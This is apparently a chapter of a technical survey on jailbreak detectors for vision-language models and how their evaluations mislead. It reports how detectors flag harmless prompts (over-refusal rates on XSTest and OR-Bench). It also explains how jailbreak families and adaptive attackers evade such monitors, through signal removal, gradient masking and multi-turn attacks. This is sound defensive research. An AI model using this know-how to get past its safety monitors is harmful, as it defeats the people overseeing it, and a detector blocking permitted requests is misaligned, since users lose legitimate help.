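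The composition of the tests doesn't explain every difference in the reported scores. Jiang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.846 for HiddenDetect on LLaVA, using FigStep images against MM-Vet. In its rerun of JailDAM's test setup, the RCS paper pairs FigStep with MM-Vet-v2 and reports only 0.577 for HiddenDetect.

### RCS: choosing a layer and a token

RCS chooses its layer by measuring how well the activations separate the near-identical benign and harmful prompts mentioned earlier. One pair is about "sniping" on a shopping site, where one prompt refers to getting the best deals and the other to attacking a person. The full set has 100 pairs, and the method computes three quantities from the last-token activations at each layer:

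- **Margin:** 2 / ‖*w*‖, the width of the gap around the plane that a linear classifier with weights *w* draws between the two groups.
- **Silhouette:** (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), averaged over all prompts. Here *a* is a prompt's average distance to its own group and *b* is its average distance to the other group. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, the value is 0.6.
- **Distance ratio:** the distance between the two group means, divided by the average spread within the groups.

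The method rescales each quantity across layers and averages the three with equal weight. On LLaVA, layer 16 scored highest at 0.799, followed by layer 15 at 0.789 and layer 14 at 0.780. Across the model's 32 layers, the correlation between this score and detector performance was above 0.8. The analysis takes less than five minutes on one GPU.

The result does not depend much on paired prompts. Layers 17, 18 and 16 ranked highest with the main experiment's unpaired training data, and layers 20, 17 and 19 ranked highest with random samples from one benign and one harmful collection. The method therefore identifies a range of layers more reliably than a particular layer.

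Being able to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts at a layer doesn't show that the layer causes jailbreaks to succeed. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, make this point about their own layer-by-layer classifiers for text-only models. To test the layers' role, they skipped the most affected ones in a version of Llama 3.1 without its safety mechanisms. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. If a detector relies on a signal that merely accompanies known jailbreaks, an adaptive attacker may be able to remove that signal without making the jailbreak less effective.

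The choice of token has a larger effect than the choice between neighbouring layers. At layer 16 of LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version of RCS had an AUROC of 0.986 with the last token alone. Averaging the last five tokens reduced it to 0.925, and averaging all tokens reduced it to 0.738. Most tokens describe the picture or the topic, so averaging over all of them dilutes any information about harm in the last token.

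### RCS: a learned projection

To make the covariance easier to estimate, RCS trains a small neural network *g* to reduce each activation from 4,096 numbers to 256. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* gives the training loss as

*L* = *α* *L*data + *β* *L*sep,

where

*L*data = ∑(same dataset) ‖*g*(*x*ᵢ) − *g*(*x*ⱼ)‖ + ∑(different datasets) max(0, *m*d − ‖*g*(*x*ᵢ) − *g*(*x*ⱼ)‖)

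*L*sep = max(0, *m*s − ‖*μ*benign − *μ*harmful‖).

Minimising *L*data pulls inputs from the same dataset together and pushes inputs from different datasets at least *m*d apart. Minimising *L*sep pushes the average benign and harmful vectors at least *m*s apart. In the main experiments, *β* is five times *α*.

*L*data rewards the network for recognising which dataset an input came from. That looks like the shortcut that made earlier detectors fail on new data, but removing the term made detection worse:

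| Features, LLaVA layer 16 | AUROC, Mahalanobis version |
|---|---|
| Projection trained with both terms | 0.988 |
| Projection trained without *L*data | 0.924 |
| Projection trained without *L*sep | 0.906 |
| Principal component analysis, 256 dimensions | 0.962 |
| No reduction, 4,096 dimensions | 0.950 |

(The 0.988 comes from a separate set of runs and differs slightly from the main result of 0.986.)

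A projection trained with only one of the terms was worse than no projection. The full projection helped more on InternVL3, another vision-language model, where it raised AUROC from 0.810 to 0.950. These gains cannot come directly from recognising datasets, because nearly all the test inputs came from datasets absent from training. A plausible explanation is that separating the benign datasets stops the network from grouping very different benign inputs into one loose cluster.

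### RCS: comparing two distances

RCS has two versions, which extend the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores of the previous section. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) fits a mean and covariance to each dataset in the projected space. If *D*ₐ(*z*) is the Mahalanobis distance from the projected vector *z* to dataset *a*, the score is

*s*MCD(*x*) = min(benign *a*) *D*ₐ(*z*) − min(harmful *a*) *D*ₐ(*z*).

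K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) scales the projected vectors to length 1 and uses the distance to the *k*-th nearest example of each kind, with *k* = 50:

*s*KCD(*x*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎benign‖ − ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎harmful‖.

A contrastive detector gives high scores to inputs that are closer to harmful examples than to benign ones. For example, it might flag any input that scores above 0, while an anomaly detector might flag any input at a distance greater than 4 from the benign data.

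| Input | Distance to benign data | Distance to harmful data | Anomaly rule | Contrastive score | Contrastive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless medical question | 6 | 9 | Flags | 6 − 9 = −3 | Lets through |
| Attack similar to known ones | 6 | 2 | Flags | 6 − 2 = +4 | Flags |
| Attack of a new kind | 6 | 9 | Flags | 6 − 9 = −3 | Lets through |

The contrastive rule corrects the false alarm on the medical question, but it misses the new attack, which has the same two distances as that question. Unlike an anomaly detector, it lets unfamiliar inputs through unless they lie closer to known attacks than to known benign inputs.

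The method's theoretical justification is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It implies that, for a given false positive rate, the detector that catches the most attacks is one that ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio *p*(*x* | harmful) / *p*(*x* | benign). An anomaly detector has no estimate of the numerator. If both groups follow normal distributions whose covariance matrices have equal determinants, the logarithm of the ratio is

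½ (*D*benign² − *D*harmful²).

MCD uses the difference between the distances instead of the difference between their squares, which can change the ranking. Distances of 6 and 4 give an MCD score of 2, and distances of 3 and 0.5 give 2.5. The differences between the squares are 20 and 8.75, so the likelihood ratio ranks the two inputs in the opposite order. The score is therefore only an approximation of the ratio, although the RCS paper describes the two as monotonically related. The lemma's guarantee covers only attacks drawn from the harmful distribution, which a new method of attack may not match.

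### How much the harmful examples help

An experiment with JailDAM tested the value of harmful examples separately from that of the model's activations. It kept JailDAM's CLIP features but trained two autoencoders, one on benign inputs and one on harmful inputs, and scored each input by the difference between their reconstruction errors. This raised AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. At the chosen thresholds, the true positive rate rose from 70.6% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%.

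The detector cited earlier is MCD on LLaVA's activations, which had an AUROC of 0.986 and a false positive rate of 15.2%. KCD had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.977, and a lower false positive rate, 10.1%. MCD's best AUROC was 0.981 on Qwen2.5-VL, with a false positive rate of 24.2%, and 0.962 on InternVL3, with a false positive rate of 17.0%.

These figures are averages over 20 training runs with different random seeds. On LLaVA, the standard deviation across runs was only 0.1 percentage points for MCD's AUROC but 5.2 points for its false positive rate. The best run flagged just 2.8% of benign inputs, so a paper that reported only that run could make the false positive rate look several times lower. MCD ranked inputs about equally well in every run, but the scores shifted relative to the threshold. The developers attribute this instability mainly to the projection network, which has about one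 million parameters but was trained on only 2,000 examples.

The 98.6% result also measures recognition of harmful text more than detection of image-based jailbreaks, because 550 of the 900 harmful test inputs contain no attack image. Those 550 consist of 350 text requests derived from FigStep and 200 text prompts from XSTest. The other 350 contain attack images, 200 with optimised perturbations and 150 from FigStep.

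### JDJN: neurons that suppress a refusal

HiddenDetect and RCS use every number in the activations they read. Gan and colleagues suspected that most of these numbers are irrelevant and cause errors on new data. Their method, Jailbreak Detection via JailNeurons (JDJN), looks for the few neurons (single coordinates of a layer's output) that stop the model from refusing.

The search starts from jailbreaks that succeeded. At a given layer with output *o*, the method multiplies each coordinate by 1 minus a mask value between 0 and 1:

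*o*′ = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *o*.

For example, the mask (0, 0.9, 0) changes the output (2, 5, 1) to (2, 0.5, 1). The rest of the model then runs on the altered output. Gradient descent adjusts the mask to minimise

*λ* ‖*m*‖₁ − log *P*("Sorry" | *x*, *m*).

The logarithmic term shrinks as a refusal becomes more likely, and the sum of the mask values penalises changes to many neurons. Together they select a small set of neurons whose suppression shifts the model from a harmful answer towards a refusal. With *λ* = 0.1, this set contained fewer than 2% of the neurons in each model.

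JDJN learns masks over the neurons in layers sampled at regular intervals, every fifth layer in LLaVA. It keeps the neurons whose mask values exceed a threshold, joins their activations from all the sampled layers, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish jailbreaks from benign inputs. The masks only select neurons, so in operation the detector reads the original activations without altering the model.

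Suppressing these neurons at a single layer of LLaVA raised the probability of "Sorry" from at most 0.001 to between 0.25 and 0.46. Suppressing five times as many random neurons never raised it above 0.005. The increase is unsurprising because Gan and colleagues had chosen the neurons for that effect, but a better test, on a different kind of attack, also showed an increase. Suppressing neurons found using only JailbreakV-28K raised the probability to between 0.18 and 0.30 on JAMLLM attacks, so the selection captures something that the two kinds of attack share.

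The selection mattered most for benign inputs. Gan and colleagues trained several classifiers on the same layers and data, changing only the features or the regularisation:

| Features, LLaVA | JAMLLM attacks detected | Benign text-only prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| JDJN's selected neurons | 94.2% | 1.9% |
| All neurons | 87.4% | 44.2% |
| All neurons, L2 regularisation | 81.2% | 21.8% |
| Principal component analysis | 77.5% | 62.6% |
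| Neurons chosen by a one-step gradient score | 89.6% | 57.7% |

The training data contained no text-only benign prompts. A classifier with access to all neurons could learn to identify benign inputs by a particular kind of image, and this rule fails when there is no image.

JDJN's neuron selection is sensitive to the target word. On Janus-pro, selecting neurons with "unfortunately" instead of "sorry" reduced accuracy on benign text-only prompts from 95.6% to 72.2%. JDJN therefore shares some of HiddenDetect's dependence on how a model phrases its refusals, although it doesn't use the word after the classifier is built.

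### One layer or several

JDJN uses layers spread through the model, while RCS gets good results from one middle layer. Gan and colleagues spread JDJN's layers because no single-layer classifier had transferred well in their preliminary test. Concentrating on layers around the twentieth, as HiddenDetect's results would suggest, sharply reduced JDJN's performance on Janus-pro.

The training data may account for this, because a broader set of examples could make additional layers less necessary. Each preliminary classifier was trained on raw activations from only two collections, whereas RCS learned a projection from three benign and three harmful collections. Neither paper tests the other's detector, so there is no direct comparison.

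### How far JDJN transfers to other attacks

Gan and colleagues trained two versions of JDJN with the same benign data, MM-Vet, but different attacks. The table gives true positive rates with the false positive rate capped at 5%.

| Training attacks | Model | JailbreakV-28K | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakV-28K | LLaVA | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
| FigStep | LLaVA | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |
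| JailbreakV-28K | Janus-pro | 99.6% | 100% | 85.3% |
| FigStep | Janus-pro | 83.8% | 100% | 77.6% |

The 100% result on FigStep does not measure transfer in any row, because JailbreakV-28K also contains FigStep-type attacks. Only JAMLLM is new to both versions of JDJN. When JDJN was trained on FigStep alone instead of the varied attacks in JailbreakV-28K, its detection of JAMLLM on LLaVA fell from 94.2% to 52.4%, below CIDER (76.6%) and JailGuard (71.0%).

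Even the higher figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Gan and colleagues compared mask thresholds by their worst accuracy over six test collections, including JAMLLM, and the thresholds in their main experiments match the best ones from this comparison. A developer could not tune the threshold on an attack they had not yet seen, and the choice can greatly affect accuracy. On Janus-pro, a threshold of 0.2 gave 85.3% accuracy on JAMLLM, while 0.4, the value used for LLaVA, gave 61.9%.

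The choice of benign training data also affects how often JDJN flags harmless inputs. When trained with MM-Vet as the benign data, it flagged at most 2.2% of inputs in any of five ordinary benign collections on LLaVA. When trained with MM-Bench, a multiple-choice test, it flagged 34.6% of text-only prompts and 34.3% of questions about screenshots. Even the version trained on MM-Vet had difficulty with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, flagging 17.0% of those from XSTest and 39.0% of those from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. It also wrongly flagged some ordinary text, including a request to list the key events of the Second World War.

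### The cost of labelled attacks

HiddenDetect needs the fewest harmful examples, but it requires a model that refuses harmful requests in recognisable words. RCS needs many more, though they don't have to be successful jailbreaks. Its training set includes 300 plain harmful requests from AdvBench. A developer can reuse this set for another model after computing new activations and training a new projection.

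JDJN's requirement is harder to meet because its examples must have worked against the model it protects. FigStep succeeded in only 1.0% of attempts on Qwen-VL and 4.3% on MiniGPT-4, so Gan and colleagues left it out of their tests on those models. At a success rate of 1%, collecting 300 examples would take about 30,000 attempts. The developer also has to decide what counts as success. Gan and colleagues labelled vague answers as jailbreaks if the model did not clearly refuse, and JDJN often classified these cases as benign.

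Training on known attacks also leaves gaps. The RCS detectors, MCD and KCD, failed to catch conversations that begin harmlessly and become harmful over several turns when the training data included no such conversations. Adding five to ten examples greatly improved detection without reducing performance on the original attacks. An operator could therefore update RCS quickly, but only after discovering the new attack and collecting a few examples of it.

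## Setting the threshold and testing on known attacks

Before deploying a detector, the developer needs to know what fraction of attacks it will catch and what fraction of benign inputs it will wrongly flag at the chosen threshold when the inputs differ from its training data. Tests on known attacks can estimate both rates, but the estimates depend heavily on which attacks and benign inputs the tester chooses.

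### How to run a test on known attacks

A careful test has five steps:

1. Divide the attacks by family and the benign inputs by source. Keep at least one whole family and several whole sources out of training.
2. Train the detector on the rest.
3. Set the threshold on separate benign data to meet a stated limit on false positives, such as 1%.
4. With the threshold fixed, measure the true positive rate on each held-out family and the false positive rate on each held-out source.
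5. Repeat the training and testing with different random seeds, and report the spread as well as the average.

A random split within one collection is not enough, because it leaves the same templates, layouts and image styles in both halves. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* avoids this by using JailbreakV-28K's own labels to split the attacks by type. It trains on two types, text jailbreaks carried over from language models and harmful requests with related images, and holds out FigStep for testing. The benign test sources are also all new to the detector.

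Datasets with different names can contain the same kind of attack. MM-SafetyBench and FigStep both contain pictures of written text, so training on one and testing on the other would show little about how a detector handles unfamiliar attacks. Gan and colleagues found a similar overlap in the neurons that JDJN selects. On LLaVA, 96% of the neurons it selected using FigStep were also selected using JailbreakV-28K, which includes FigStep samples. For JAMLLM, the share was 48%.

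If several attack families are available, the tester can hold out each in turn. The lowest result matters as much as the average, because an attacker can use whichever family works best.

Repeated runs show how much a result varies by chance, as with MCD's unstable false positive rate, but they don't make up for a small test set. Liang and colleagues tested LoD on 400 benign inputs. A detector that flags four of them has a measured false positive rate of 1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%. Even if a detector flags none of *n* benign inputs, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*. A developer therefore needs about 300 benign inputs to support a claim of less than 1%, and about 3,000 for less than 0.1%.

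### Setting the threshold on separate data

If the tester picks the threshold after seeing the test scores, the result shows how well the detector would perform with an ideal threshold, which an operator can't count on finding. RCS, LoD and JDJN each used a different rule to set the threshold.

The RCS threshold is the value that maximised a weighted combination of F1 and balanced accuracy on a validation split of the training data. F1 balances precision and recall, while balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of benign inputs let through. Balanced accuracy therefore rises equally when a detector catches another 1% of attacks or lets through another 1% of benign inputs. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, these amount to one attack and 999 benign inputs in every 100,000 inputs. Choosing the threshold this way may partly explain why MCD flagged 15.2% of benign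 test inputs, although the move to new benign sources could also have raised the rate.

The RCS developers were careful with their other settings. Grouping the training data into eight benign clusters and one harmful cluster, instead of using one cluster per dataset, raised MCD's F1 from 0.912 to 0.922. They had found this improvement on test data, so they kept the original design for their main results.

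LoD sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of scores on about 200 MOAT inputs, and its false positive rate on SEED-Bench was well below 10%. On LLaVA, every attack scored above the threshold, and Liang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.988. These two results imply that LoD flagged about 2.4% of the SEED-Bench inputs. The same calculation gives 3.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and 1.0% for CogVLM. On MM-Vet2, the average input scored above the threshold, so the false positive rate was probably far higher. The same threshold can therefore give very different false positive rates on different benign sources.

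Gan and colleagues capped JDJN's false positive rate at 5% on MM-Vet, which also supplied its benign training data. A low rate on MM-Vet may not carry over to other sources. On MiniGPT-4, JDJN flagged none of the MM-Vet inputs but 9.2% of the MM-Bench inputs.

### When attacks are rare

Test sets often contain about as many attacks as benign inputs, but most real traffic is benign. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 inputs include 100 attacks and 99,900 benign ones. The table applies published rates for MCD and JDJN on LLaVA to this traffic.

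| | MCD | JDJN |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| False positive rate | 15.2% | 1.9% |
| Attacks flagged, out of 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Benign inputs flagged, out of 99,900 | 15,185 | 1,898 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.6% | 4.7% |

With equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, about 86% of MCD's alarms would be correct. The table does not allow a fair comparison of the two detectors because their rates come from different tests. JDJN's rates come from JAMLLM attacks and ordinary text-only prompts, while MCD's come from a mixed benchmark that includes benign prompts chosen to be difficult.

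If *π* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

precision = *πT* / (*πT* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

When *π* is small, the false positive rate matters far more than the true positive rate. If JDJN caught every attack, its precision would rise only from 4.7% to 5.0%. Halving its false positive rate would raise it to 9.0%. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag no more than about 0.09% of benign inputs.

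The share of alarms that are correct also depends heavily on how common attacks are assumed to be. If one input in 100 were an attack, 33% of JDJN's alarms and 6% of MCD's would be correct.

The RCS paper acknowledges that real traffic is mostly benign and suggests that an operator could set a stricter threshold, with a false positive rate below 1%. It cites MCD's AUROC of nearly 0.99 as a sign that the detector would still catch most attacks, but AUROC alone does not show how many attacks it would catch at that threshold.

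### Why a high AUROC does not settle performance at 1%

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an operator who can accept at most 1% false positives can use only a narrow range of them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 benign inputs score above every attack, and the other 980 score below every attack. An attack then outranks a benign input in 98% of pairs, so AUROC is 0.98. A 1% limit allows ten false alarms, so the threshold must be above at least ten of the 20 high-scoring benign inputs. Every attack scores below that threshold, so the detector misses them all.

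The general limit follows from the shape of the curve. Suppose that the detector catches a share *t* of attacks at a false positive rate of *α*. The curve can't be higher than *t* to the left of *α*, or higher than 1 to its right, so

AUROC ≤ *αt* + (1 − *α*), and therefore *t* ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/*α*.

At a false positive rate of 1%, an AUROC of 0.9999 guarantees that the detector catches at least 99% of attacks, and an AUROC of 0.995 guarantees at least 50%. An AUROC of 0.99 or below doesn't guarantee any minimum. MCD's AUROC is 0.986, so its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate may well be high, but it would have to be measured directly.

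Liang and colleagues measured both quantities for several detectors, using SEED-Bench as the benign set:

| Detector | Model | Attack | AUROC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | CogVLM | MML | 0.913 | 0% |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA | UMK | 0.931 | 12.0% |
| GradSafe | LLaVA | VAJM | 0.768 | 38.0% |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA | VAJM | 0.993 | 80.2% |

MML disguises the request by encoding it across image and text, while VAJM and UMK use gradients to optimise the image's pixels. The choice of metric can change which detector looks better. Across all five attacks on LLaVA, HiddenDetect had a higher average AUROC than GradSafe (0.867 versus 0.730), but GradSafe caught more attacks at a 1% false positive rate (56.8% versus 49.1%).

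### One detector in six tests

HiddenDetect is a useful case because several groups have tested it on LLaVA models.

| Test | LLaVA version | Attacks | Benign inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 1.6 | XSTest, FigStep text and images, MM-SafetyBench | XSTest, 300 written questions, MM-Vet | Average AUROC 0.922 |
| RCS paper, main benchmark | 1.6 | XSTest, FigStep text and images, perturbed images | XSTest, the same 300 questions, VizWiz | AUROC 0.901 |
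| RCS paper, JailDAM's setup | Not specified | MM-SafetyBench, FigStep, JailbreakV-28K | MM-Vet-v2 | AUROC 0.805 |
| Liang and colleagues, main test | 1.6 | MML, JOOD, HADES, VAJM, UMK | SEED-Bench | Average AUROC 0.867, lowest 0.453 |
| Liang and colleagues, supplementary test | 1.6 | Same five | MM-Vet2 | Average AUROC 0.807, lowest 0.325 |
| Gan and colleagues | 1.5 | Successful JailbreakV-28K, FigStep and JAMLLM attacks | MM-Vet | True positive rate 33.5% to 55.2%, with false positives capped at 5% |

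The closest match to the original result, 0.901, comes from a benchmark that is only partly an independent check, because it shares much of its data with the original test. XSTest and the FigStep text collection supply 550 of the benchmark's 900 harmful inputs and 550 of its 1,000 benign ones.

In the LoD paper, Liang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect with the same LLaVA version and layers (16 to 29) that its developers used, so neither explains the lower average. HiddenDetect's AUROC varied widely between attacks, with 0.998 on HADES but 0.453, slightly worse than chance, on MML.

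The choice of benign inputs also affected detection, but the direction of the effect varied by model. When Liang and colleagues replaced SEED-Bench with MM-Vet2 as the benign set and kept the attacks the same, HiddenDetect's average AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.807 on LLaVA and from 0.941 to 0.820 on CogVLM, but rose from 0.676 to 0.816 on Qwen2.5-VL.

Gan and colleagues' figures look much worse, but an AUROC of 0.90 is compatible with a true positive rate anywhere from 0 to about 95% at a false positive rate of 5%. They also tested only on successful attacks and used an older version of LLaVA. With so many differences, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Comparing a new detector's score with HiddenDetect's published figure would therefore show little, and the new paper has to run both detectors on the same inputs.

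### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that separates attacks from benign inputs in a particular dataset but has nothing to do with harm. If every attack in the training data includes an image and every benign input is plain text, a detector can score perfectly by checking for an image.

Gan and colleagues showed how much this can matter by training JDJN on the same JailbreakV-28K attacks with three different benign sets. The table gives the false positive rates on each set.

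| Benign training data | Model | MM-Vet | MM-Bench | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | LLaVA | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| MM-Vet | Qwen-VL | 0.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| MM-Vet | MiniGPT-4 | 0% | 9.2% | 4.5% |
| MM-Bench | LLaVA | 16.8% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MM-Bench | Qwen-VL | 42.3% | 0% | 32.2% |
| MM-Bench | MiniGPT-4 | 73.4% | 0% | 86.5% |
| Text-only prompts | LLaVA | 28.5% | 21.0% | 0% |
| Text-only prompts | Qwen-VL | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
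| Text-only prompts | MiniGPT-4 | 7.2% | 65.3% | 0% |

When the benign training and test data came from the same source, JDJN flagged at most 0.5% of inputs. Testing only on that source would have shown almost no difference between a detector that worked fairly well on other data and one that flagged 86.5% of ordinary text prompts.

Gan and colleagues suggest that the detector learned superficial cues. MM-Bench questions ask for one of four options, so the answer format alone could distinguish them from attacks. When the benign training data was text-only, the presence of an image could also have served as a cue. MM-Vet consists of open-ended questions about images, which makes both cues less useful.

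This explanation fits the MM-Bench results on all three models. The text-only results are less clear. On Qwen-VL, the detector trained on text-only prompts flagged just 4.5% of MM-Vet inputs and 0.5% of MM-Bench inputs, although its training data contained the same shortcut. A detector doesn't always learn a shortcut in its training data, and the developer can only find out whether it has by testing on other sources.

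Better-matched data can remove some shortcuts. FigStep's text requests ask for step-by-step instructions, so Jiang and colleagues wrote half of their 300 harmless questions in the same format. A detector that recognised only the format would flag those too. An equivalent test for images would use pictures of harmless sentences in FigStep's layout. The RCS benchmark includes inputs with and without images in both classes, so a detector can't separate the classes just by whether an image is present.

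### What near-perfect scores may measure

Liang and colleagues attribute LoD's average AUROC of 0.9999 to the little overlap between scores for benign and attack inputs. On LLaVA, the highest reconstruction error for any SEED-Bench input was 0.238, while the lowest errors for MML, HADES and VAJM attacks were 0.443, 0.245 and 0.374. But AUROC itself measures this separation, so their explanation leaves open why the two groups' scores are so far apart.

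LoD may have detected harm in all the attacks. It may also have benefited from the similarity between its benign training and test data, since GQA and SEED-Bench both consist largely of questions about what an image shows. With MM-Vet2 as the benign set, attack and benign scores overlapped, which suggests that this similarity helped. LoD's AUROC on LLaVA was then 0.971 for MML and 0.964 for JOOD, too low to guarantee any detection at a false positive rate of 1%.

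The choice of test data can make attacks easy for almost any detector to separate from benign inputs. When the RCS researchers plotted LLaVA's activations in two dimensions, the benign inputs and attacks in JailDAM's setup formed visibly separate clusters, but the two classes overlapped substantially in a plot of all their datasets.

Before concluding that a detector recognises harm, a tester can check whether its score could come from differences between the data sources. One way is to run the same test on features from an unrelated model, as the RCS experiments did with FLAVA. Another is to train the detector to distinguish two benign sources. If it does so almost perfectly, a near-perfect score on attacks from one source and benign inputs from another could reflect the sources alone.

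### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Benign and harmful prompts in the same format still differ in vocabulary. A detector that reacts to words such as "kill" may do well when tested with ordinary benign questions but wrongly flag a request to kill a frozen computer process. XSTest checks for this error with 250 safe prompts in ten categories and 200 unsafe ones. In Jiang and colleagues' own tests on LLaVA, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.868 on XSTest, compared with 0.976 on the FigStep text requests and their harmless counterparts.

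JDJN flagged fewer benign prompts on Janus-pro than on LLaVA, with rates of 9.0% versus 17.0% on XSTest and 28.0% versus 39.0% on OR-Bench. Gan and colleagues argue that these prompts are deliberately extreme and do not represent everyday use. They also cite reports that GPT-4 and Gemini refuse more than 90% of OR-Bench prompts.

The first argument is reasonable, since prompts like those in OR-Bench are a small part of normal use, but even a small share can add many false alarms. If 5% of benign traffic resembled XSTest and the rest resembled ordinary text prompts, JDJN's overall false positive rate on LLaVA would rise from 1.9% to about 2.7%. With one attack in 1,000 inputs, its precision would fall from 4.7% to 3.4%. The comparison with GPT-4 and Gemini is weaker because a detector's refusals add to those of the model it protects. The relevant number is how many harmless prompts the detector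 blocks that the model would have answered.

These prompts also need their own false positive rate in the results. XSTest supplies 250 of the 1,000 benign inputs in the RCS benchmark. A detector that flagged 60% of the XSTest prompts and no other benign inputs would have an overall false positive rate of 15%, and so would one that flagged 15% of the inputs from each source. The first detector might be acceptable for a general assistant but useless to a crime novelist.

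### Attacks that did not work

Many tests also include attacks that the model refused. Gan and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded with no detector in place:

| Model | JailbreakV-28K | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 79.5% | 91.2% | 90.4% |
| Janus-pro | 88.1% | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| Qwen-VL | 45.1% | 1.0% | 65.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 41.1% | 4.3% | 75.3% |

Removing failed attacks changes the test set only modestly on LLaVA and Janus-pro, but on Qwen-VL more than half of the JailbreakV-28K attempts failed. If a detector caught 95% of those failed attempts but only 50% of the successful ones, its true positive rate over all attempts would be about 75%, even though it missed half of the attacks that worked. This is a particular risk for detectors that rely on signs of refusal, such as HiddenDetect.

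Failed attacks can also make a detector look worse than it is. The RCS paper describes this problem with JailGuard on Qwen2.5-VL. The model consistently refused most of the inputs with optimised perturbations, so JailGuard found little divergence and let them through. These inputs were counted as missed attacks, although the model had given no harmful answer.

Liang and colleagues don't say whether they tested LoD only on attacks that succeeded, so its 99.9% detection rate may include inputs that the model would have refused anyway. An operator may still want to flag failed attacks, for example to identify a user who keeps trying. Reporting separate detection rates for successful and failed attacks shows how well a detector catches each kind.

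The joint success rate, calculated from the success rate and the detection rate, is the share of attempts that both produce a harmful answer and evade the detector. On LLaVA, 90.4% of JAMLLM attempts succeeded without a detector. HiddenDetect missed 66.0% of those successes and JDJN missed 5.8%, so the joint success rate was about 60% with HiddenDetect and 5% with JDJN. For FigStep on Qwen-VL, the joint success rate could not exceed 1.0% even if the detector flagged nothing.

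## How defences have fared against attackers who adapt to them

Since 2017, researchers have attacked defences that looked strong in their developers' tests, using methods designed for each one. They began with image classifiers and have more recently covered language models and web agents. Most of the defences failed. However, the researchers chose which defences to attack and what counted as failure, so the totals should be interpreted with care.

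### Ten detectors of adversarial images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A person might still see a truck in a photograph that the classifier labels as a frog. By 2017, several groups had turned from labelling such images correctly to detecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them.

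Carlini and Wagner used three threat models. An attacker with zero knowledge is unaware of the detector, so this test is a static evaluation. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the detector and all its parameters. An attacker with limited knowledge knows how the defender trained the detector but must train a copy on different data. Carlini and Wagner measured whether attacks succeeded and how much they distorted the image. Distortion is the average Euclidean distance between the original image and the altered one, and a useful detector should at least force the attacker to increase it.

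Six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested did much worse than their developers had reported, even against an attacker unaware of the detector, because the tests used a stronger attack. None withstood an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two gave a worthwhile amount only on simple images.

Three of the detectors read the classifier's inner layers, as activation-based detectors do:

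| What the detector reads | Unaware attacker | Attacker with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate layers, using a second neural network | 81% detected, 28% false positives | Evaded, with distortion up from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Final hidden layer, using the density of training examples nearby | Detected on handwritten digits but not on photographs | Evaded on digits, with distortion up from 2.05 to 3.81 |
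| Inner layers, using principal components | 56% detected, 40% false positives on photographs | Not reported |

The second neural network had caught 99% of weaker attacks. A distortion of 0.227 was still too small for a person to see.

The density detector is closely related to the nearest-neighbour detectors described earlier. On photographs, it scored 80% of the altered images as more normal than the originals. On digits, it forced the attacker to distort the image 86% more, enough that people could begin to notice. Keeping the training data secret did not help, because an attacker with a separate sample of 5% of the data did equally well.

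Another detector, which checked for unusual values in an image's last principal components, worked on handwritten digits because of a quirk in the dataset. Carlini and Wagner found that these components mostly described the border pixels, which are almost always black in the digit images and which typical attacks happened to change. On photographs, normal and attacked images did not differ in this way.

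In the last example, the detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged inputs whose label varied between runs. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the failure to their objective function, which gave gradient descent little useful signal, and designed another. If they had stopped at the first attack, the detector would have looked fairly robust.

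### When the attack fails but the defence is weak

That failed attempt is a case of gradient masking, which turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and circumvented seven, all of which relied on what they called obfuscated gradients.

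The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can obscure its gradients. It can include a step with no usable derivative, add randomness so the gradient changes from run to run, or pass the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient explodes or vanishes. Standard attacks then fail to find adversarial examples that do exist. Athalye and colleagues developed a separate technique for each case.

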